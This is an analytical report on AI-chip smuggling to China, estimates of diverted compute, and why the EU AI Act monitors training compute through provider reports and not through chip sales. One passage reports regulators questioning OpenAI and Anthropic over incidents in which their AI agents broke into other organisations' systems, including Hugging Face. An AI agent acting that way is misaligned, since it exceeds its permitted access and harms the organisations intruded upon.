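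Prosecutors allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed, according to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Some of the servers contained Blackwell chips. The servers in the March case allegedly went through a company in Southeast Asia instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Sending AI Tech to China* (2026).

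Epoch AI counted a chip twice only if the chip was both in the $2.5 billion worth of servers and among the 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find. The chips ordered through Japan may be in neither group. The Justice Department used the $2.5 billion figure for the servers in the March case, according to the investment newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*, and those servers allegedly went through the Southeast Asian company. And if the servers ordered through Japan never entered the records of Megaspeed's imports, their chips can't be among the 50,000 GPUs.

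Even if every one of those servers is in both entries, the overlap is at most about 7% of the alleged total. A thousand servers with eight GPUs each would hold 8,000 GPUs, or between 8,000 and 20,000 H100e depending on the model. In the worst case, all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs would be Supermicro's, and the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. Epoch AI's diversion median would then drop by about 30%, to around 375,000. The combined estimate would fall less, because the grey-market method doesn't use these cases directly.

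The indictment is also a reason to raise the estimate. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs had gone to China. That is harder to believe now that prosecutors allege Megaspeed was part of the scheme. If the Japanese orders are new, they should also be added to the total. On present evidence, Epoch AI's claim that the two cases were separate is out of date, but its estimate isn't clearly too high.

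### What the estimates say about monitoring

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is only about 3% of all the AI computing power that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But most of that computing power is in the United States. About 5 million H100e was elsewhere, and China had acquired around 1.2 million of that legally or from its own factories. The other 3.8 million had supposedly gone to other countries. If most smuggled chips came from that 3.8 million, roughly a sixth of it had been smuggled into China, though the share could be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

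The 660,000 H100e are enough for about 200 fleets of 3,200 H100s, which matters to a monitor who wants to know who could train a large model. Some of those chips would be less useful than others, because Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters and, according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers could keep them running.

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025. Legal sales were growing about 2.5-fold a year, so smuggling may have grown only slightly faster than the market. This is weak evidence that monitoring did not get much better or worse.

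Sellers' checks failed to stop the largest known schemes. The server maker in the December indictment put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but prosecutors allege that orders continued under other names. The order for the appliance company's 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that the inspectors would find the chips there, then shipped the chips to China some weeks later. Purchase orders, shipping papers and messages have been much more useful afterwards, once investigators knew whom to look at.

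CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes at least one exception, an order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million. Employees of a chip company, probably Nvidia, became suspicious, and the server maker held the order and refunded the buyer's deposit. One of the defendants then allegedly tried to get 500 H100s through another company in Thailand. Epoch AI's list leaves out failed attempts like the server order, so its estimate covers the chips that got through but not those the checks stopped.

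No country has a registry for AI chips, so no study compares diversion with and without one. Comparing one year with the next doesn't help much either, because the H20 ban gave Chinese buyers a new reason to smuggle in 2025. The licence requirement that took effect in five countries in November 2026 might allow a better comparison, if researchers can track shipments there and in neighbouring countries where no licence is required. They would have to account for smugglers moving to those neighbouring countries.

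### Data that would narrow the range

An audit of Megaspeed would improve the estimate more than almost any other piece of evidence. The company announced one in November 2026 to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Under the simplified calculation above, with a 25% detection rate, the estimate would fall to about 430,000 H100e if all 50,000 missing GPUs turned up, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them had gone to China. Someone independent would need to test the machines, because the Supermicro case allegedly involved dummy servers. The Supermicro trial could also establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

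New cases are hard to incorporate into the estimate. Tom's Hardware also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and its article *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* covers another case that came after Epoch AI's study. If a researcher adds such cases to the list and still divides by 25%, the estimate rises by four times the number of chips in each case. But the amount smuggled in 2025 doesn't change when prosecutors learn about it in 2026, so the detection rate should go up instead, and nobody knows by how much.

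Serial numbers could give a direct estimate of the detection rate. Suppose investigators obtained the serial numbers of 100 randomly chosen smuggled servers in China and found that 25 belonged to cases they already knew about. The detection rate would then be about 25%, give or take 8 or 9 percentage points. The total would be uncertain by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of eight if the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Investigators would need sellers' lists of serial numbers to match the servers to cases, and a registry would have those lists in one place.

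Getting a random sample would be the hard part. Photographs in online listings sometimes show smuggled servers, but they over-represent small dealers. CNAS notes that researchers could trace Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers had collected the hardware, and that nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over smuggled servers. Chinese authorities may also punish anyone who collects such evidence. CNAS therefore wants American intelligence agencies to estimate the scale of smuggling and share their findings with BIS. In 2025, the BIS unit that handled intelligence mainly used it to review licence applications, which smugglers rarely submit.

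## Why the EU AI Act does not monitor chip sales

The EU AI Act does not require anyone to report the sale of AI chips. Instead, the European Commission relies on each model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to report how much computing power the training used. An honest report is better evidence than a sales record because the provider knows what its chips were doing, but if the provider is dishonest, the Commission has to find out how much computing power was used some other way.

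### What providers have to report

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to evaluate the model, reduce any risks the evaluation reveals, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". A provider should therefore often give notice before it has finished training. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that has reserved thousands of chips for three months can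 work out in advance how much computation they will perform.

The Act doesn't define when a provider "knows". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say that a provider knows once it has settled the model's design and committed chips to the final run, but different parts of the study put that point a few days, one to three weeks, or three to four weeks before training begins. The study recommends that the notice state how many chips the provider will use, of what type, at what utilisation and for how long. Under Article 52, the notice has to include only the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement.

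Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Annex XI* requires it to cover the computing power used in training, the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption, the number of parameters and the number of data points. The annex doesn't mention the number of chips or who supplied them.

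The AI Office can still check a provider's figure without any hardware data. Erben and colleagues give the usual approximation:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

The formula gives about 10^25 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The study recommends that providers report the formula's estimate alongside one based on their chips. A provider that wanted to understate its training compute would then have to falsify two sets of numbers and make them agree.

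### What the Commission can do about a missing notice

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider never reported it. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt this by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to meet the conditions. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's number of users, abilities and training compute. It can estimate that compute from the training's cost, length or energy use, so it could use evidence about chips to support a designation if it had any.

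Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and information from the provider of a model, but the relevant article gives it no equivalent power over the company that sold or rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues consider the legal authority to obtain data from cloud companies "unclear".

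The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

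The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that both companies received further questions in November about how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. None of the questions reported so far concerns chip purchases.

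One of the incidents also showed how much the EU depends on what companies choose to publish. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### A developer that buys 3,300 H100s and stays silent

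Suppose a company in the EU buys 3,300 H100s for about $80 million, trains a model on them at 40% utilisation and tells nobody. The training passes 10^25 FLOP on day 88. If the company knew two weeks before training that it would pass this threshold, its notice is due by the day training begins. Even if it could claim not to have known until day 88, the notice is due by day 102.

The table assumes that the chips arrived three months before training and that the company releases the model in the EU on day 150.

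| When | What the AI Office could learn | From whom | What a sales record would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, three months before training | That the company has bought the chips | An employee or a journalist | The buyer's name, the number and type of chips, and the delivery address |
| Final planning, about two weeks before training | That the model will cross the threshold | An employee | Nothing new |
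| Training, days 1 to 88 | That a long training run is under way | An employee or someone at the data centre | Nothing new, unless the company buys or sells more chips |
| Release, day 150 | What the model can do and, on request, how the company trained it | The scientific panel, business customers and the company itself | A figure to compare with the company's answers |

Until a model is released, the AI Office depends almost entirely on someone giving it information. In August it made this easier by opening a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints from the public, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

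After the release, anyone can test the model. Erben and colleagues suggest using the usual relationship between compute and performance to look for models that do unusually well for their reported training compute. Such a result would give the AI Office a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had underreported its compute. The developer may have found a better method or trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

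A sales record would have identified the company about eight months before the release. If the seller had up to two months to report, as under the American draft rule described earlier, the AI Office would still have had about six months to remind the company of its duty to give notice. A reminder may be enough to get an inexperienced start-up to comply.

But the AI Office might not have been able to make the company answer. The Office's power to demand information covers providers of general-purpose models, and a company that has bought chips but not released a model could argue that it isn't one. It might also have bought the chips to run other companies' models. A sales record would be far more useful if the law also required buyers to answer questions about large purchases.

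A sales record also could not prove that the training crossed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20–60%. Over 88 days, 3,300 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the bottom of that range and 1.5 × 10^25 at the top, so the developer could plausibly claim to be on either side of the threshold. With 33,000 chips, the developer could not plausibly claim to be below it, because even 20% utilisation would give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period.

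The recorded buyer would also be somebody else if the company had rented its chips. If it had rented them in Texas, a record of EU sales would not include them, but the company would have the same duties when it released the model in Europe.

A company that trains a model but never offers it in the EU might have no duty to report it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a notice that may be due before training starts. The sensible reading is that the early notice applies to a company that intends to release its model in the EU. But a company can easily deny that intention, and a record of chip sales doesn't reveal it.

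If the company did break the law, its fine would probably be modest. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a start-up that had spent $80 million on chips would risk a fine much smaller than that. Losing access to the European market would hurt more. The Commission might also have more than five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

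### Why chip sales were left out

The EU doesn't seem to have officially explained why the Act leaves out chip sales. The Act's preamble comes closest to giving a reason for relying on providers when it explains why they can know their training compute in advance, but it doesn't discuss sales records as an alternative. The public positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of member states all concentrated on the duties of AI companies. The three institutions settled the final text in closed meetings, though, so somebody could have suggested monitoring chips and left no public record. The explanations that follow are inferences from the Act's design and history.

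The most convincing explanation is that lawmakers added the compute rules late. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use and barely covered general-purpose models, which have no particular use. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, lawmakers wrote a parallel set of rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared, using training compute to identify them. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls these rules "a late addition" that nearly derailed the law, because some governments feared for European developers such as Mistral.

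In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that providers of large models register them and describe the computing power and training time used. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. Negotiators agreed on the present system in December. Because the question of whether to regulate models was still open a few weeks before the deal, probably nobody wanted to start designing a hardware registry.

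The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, so lateness doesn't explain why the Act still leaves out chip sales. The consolidated version shows no changes to Articles 51 or 52. The package was meant to simplify the rules, which made it a poor opportunity to propose that chip sellers file new reports.

Another explanation is that the Act is an internal-market law, whose duties fall mainly on companies that supply or use AI. Its purpose, according to Article 1 in a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is "to improve the functioning of the internal market" and to encourage trustworthy AI. A company that sells servers is not supplying an AI model. This explains why the drafters started with companies that supply or use AI, but it would not have stopped them from covering chip sales too. The Act already requires some suppliers of components for high-risk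 AI systems to give information to the system's provider. The EU's Chips Act, which monitors the semiconductor industry, also rests partly on internal-market powers.

The Act's exclusions explain less about why it does not monitor chip sales. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That would justify exempting a defence ministry's chips, but not a commercial developer's. The research exclusion is more relevant, because chips are several steps further from the market than a finished model. Yet the early notice shows that lawmakers were willing to look at a model before its release when they thought it worthwhile.

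Lawmakers may also have assumed that chips belonged under export control, which the EU handles through its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation for goods with both civilian and military uses. But that regulation is about goods leaving the EU, so relying on it left sales within the EU unmonitored, such as a German company buying H100s from a Dutch distributor.

Although most AI chip designers are outside Europe, the EU could have made a report a condition of selling chips to a European buyer. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. For chips, the importer or distributor would often be a European company.

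The location of the chips is a better practical reason. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and a European sales record would cover less than a fifth of the world's total even if the EU had all the computing power outside the United States and China. Most models above the threshold come from American companies, and the EU can much more easily require those companies to report their training compute than require a report every time Nvidia sells a server in Virginia. There is no evidence that lawmakers reasoned this way, but it is a good argument for the system they chose.

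### Other EU laws that could carry it

Several other EU laws deal with chips or data centres, but none would have revealed that the company with 3,300 H100s might be developing a large model.

| Law | What it covers now | What it would show of the 3,300 H100s | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act (2023) | Supply chains, shortages and early signs of disruption | At most, part of a market total | Reports that name buyers |
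| Dual-Use Regulation (2021) | Exports of listed goods from the EU | Nothing while the chips stay in the EU | A separate duty to report imports and domestic sales |
| Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) | Yearly reports from data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | A site using nearly 5 megawatts | The number and type of AI chips, and their main users |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (planned) | Not yet law | Nothing yet | A duty to declare large groups of AI chips |

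Monitoring chip sales to find AI developers would give the Chips Act a new purpose. The Act looks like the natural place for this because it already has the Commission and member states monitor the semiconductor supply chain, but its purpose is to prevent a repeat of the shortages that stopped European car factories in 2021. The Commission's strongest power to demand information from chip companies applies only once the EU has declared a supply crisis, and it covers production capacity and disruptions. To find developers, the Commission would need to know about the companies' customers outside a crisis too. Companies that accepted questions about shortages might object to the law being used for this new purpose.

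The Commission put a revision of the Chips Act on its work programme for 2026. The revision could add reporting on sales of AI chips, although the Commission has presented it mainly as industrial policy. A proposal made in 2026 would normally take more than a year to pass the Parliament and Council, so the revision can't yet provide any records of sales.

Under the Dual-Use Regulation, exporters need a licence for listed goods and must keep records of their exports for five years. In 2025 the EU added some advanced computing chips to the list. If the silent company later sold its servers outside the EU, there might be a record of the sale, if the list covered that type of chip. The rules would not produce a record of the original purchase. National customs authorities would have seen the servers arrive from Asia or America, but tariff codes don't distinguish a server full of H100s from other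 computers.

Data-centre reporting comes closest. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators report the power their computing equipment can draw, the energy they use and a measure of server capacity. The 500-kilowatt minimum corresponds to about 330 H100s, so the company's site, at nearly ten times that size, would have to report. However, the report doesn't give the number of AI chips, and a bank's ordinary servers could also use 5 megawatts. Reports are also annual, due by 15 May for the previous year. If the company trained its model from January to March 2026, the energy would appear in a report due in May 2027.

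Adding a line for AI chips would be a small change to a form that operators already fill in. The new line would also cover older chips, and operators could name any customer with exclusive use of a large share of them. An annual report would be too slow to catch a three-month training run in progress, so operators would also have to report large additions within a few weeks. The directive is an energy law, so it is an odd place for this information, but the Commission could use the same reporting system under another law.

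The planned Cloud and AI Development Act might be that law. The Commission announced it in 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and it too was on the 2026 work programme. A law that makes data centres easier to build could reasonably require operators to report which chips are in them. But the Act's main aim is to attract investment, and its supporters may resist anything that makes Europe look more bureaucratic than its competitors.

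The EU also plans publicly supported "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. At 40% utilisation, one of these could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The EU does not need a new law to monitor them, because it can make public money conditional on knowing who uses the chips and for what.

### The dispute over an outdated threshold

The value of a sales record depends on where the EU sets its threshold, and many people think the current one, 10^25 FLOP, is out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The official text from late July still had the same threshold.

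Erben and colleagues projected how many models would be affected at three dates up to August 2026, with uncertainty ranges that ran from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission could make this change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

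If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the company with 3,300 H100s would need almost two and a half years to cross it, so it would hardly matter if the company stayed silent. To cross it in 88 days, a company would need 33,000 H100s, which would cost about $800 million. A company would struggle to spend that much without investors, journalists or an electricity company noticing. Raising the threshold therefore weakens the case for a sales record, because fewer developers above the threshold would be unknown to the AI Office.

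The law firm Slaughter and May argues that the present approach, which relies on training compute, may be too wide and too narrow, since it can overwhelm the AI Office with models while missing capable ones that took less compute. It gives the example of distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total.

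Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model is also presumed to become a provider if the modification takes at least a third of the original training compute (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that would take about 1,100 H100s running for 88 days. Endal and colleagues point out that a company may have trouble working out whether it meets the threshold if the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute, and that much smaller modifications can change a model's risks. If the EU lowered its thresholds to cover these smaller modifications, anyone using sales records to find them would have to pick out purchases of a few hundred chips, which are too common to follow up.

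A sales record would be most useful with a threshold between these extremes, high enough to exclude most buyers but low enough to include unknown developers. The current threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is roughly in that range, but it won't stay there if the number of chips needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

### Whether to add it

The best argument for adding chip records is that the AI Act has no independent source of information about training compute. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims, including those about compute use. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers made a broader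 recommendation the same month. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls on Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

Neither statement, as reported by Uuk or in the advisers' abstract, asks for monitoring of chip sales. Erben and colleagues come closer, including among their options for finding undeclared training runs a database of large computing clusters and their owners, and identity checks on cloud customers. They leave both out of their final suggestions, recommending instead the two-way calculation of training compute, a search for models that perform suspiciously well, and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that intrusive checks could seem heavy-handed and that cloud companies may want to protect their customers' confidentiality.

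The first argument against monitoring chip sales is that a European record would cover only a minority of the world's chips. Sellers would have to report commercially sensitive orders, and the AI Office would have to store and investigate them. The AI Office already knows the largest developers, most of which train their models in America. Staff who questioned European companies about servers would have less time to examine the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. On present evidence, the AI Office's more urgent problem is getting full answers from providers it already knows.

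An easier first step would be to improve the reports that providers already make. The Commission can amend Annex XI by delegated act, so it could require providers to state the number and type of chips they used, where the chips were and who owned them. The AI Office could compare the answers with cloud companies' public statements and outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. This would make false reports easier to detect, but it would not help with a provider that never reports.

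To find that provider, the EU would do better to have data-centre operators declare their AI chips than to have sellers report each sale. The reporting threshold could be around 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would exclude most businesses but include the company in the example. These declarations would still miss models trained abroad. To find those, the EU would need an agreement to exchange records with the United States, which has no general registry of AI chips to share.
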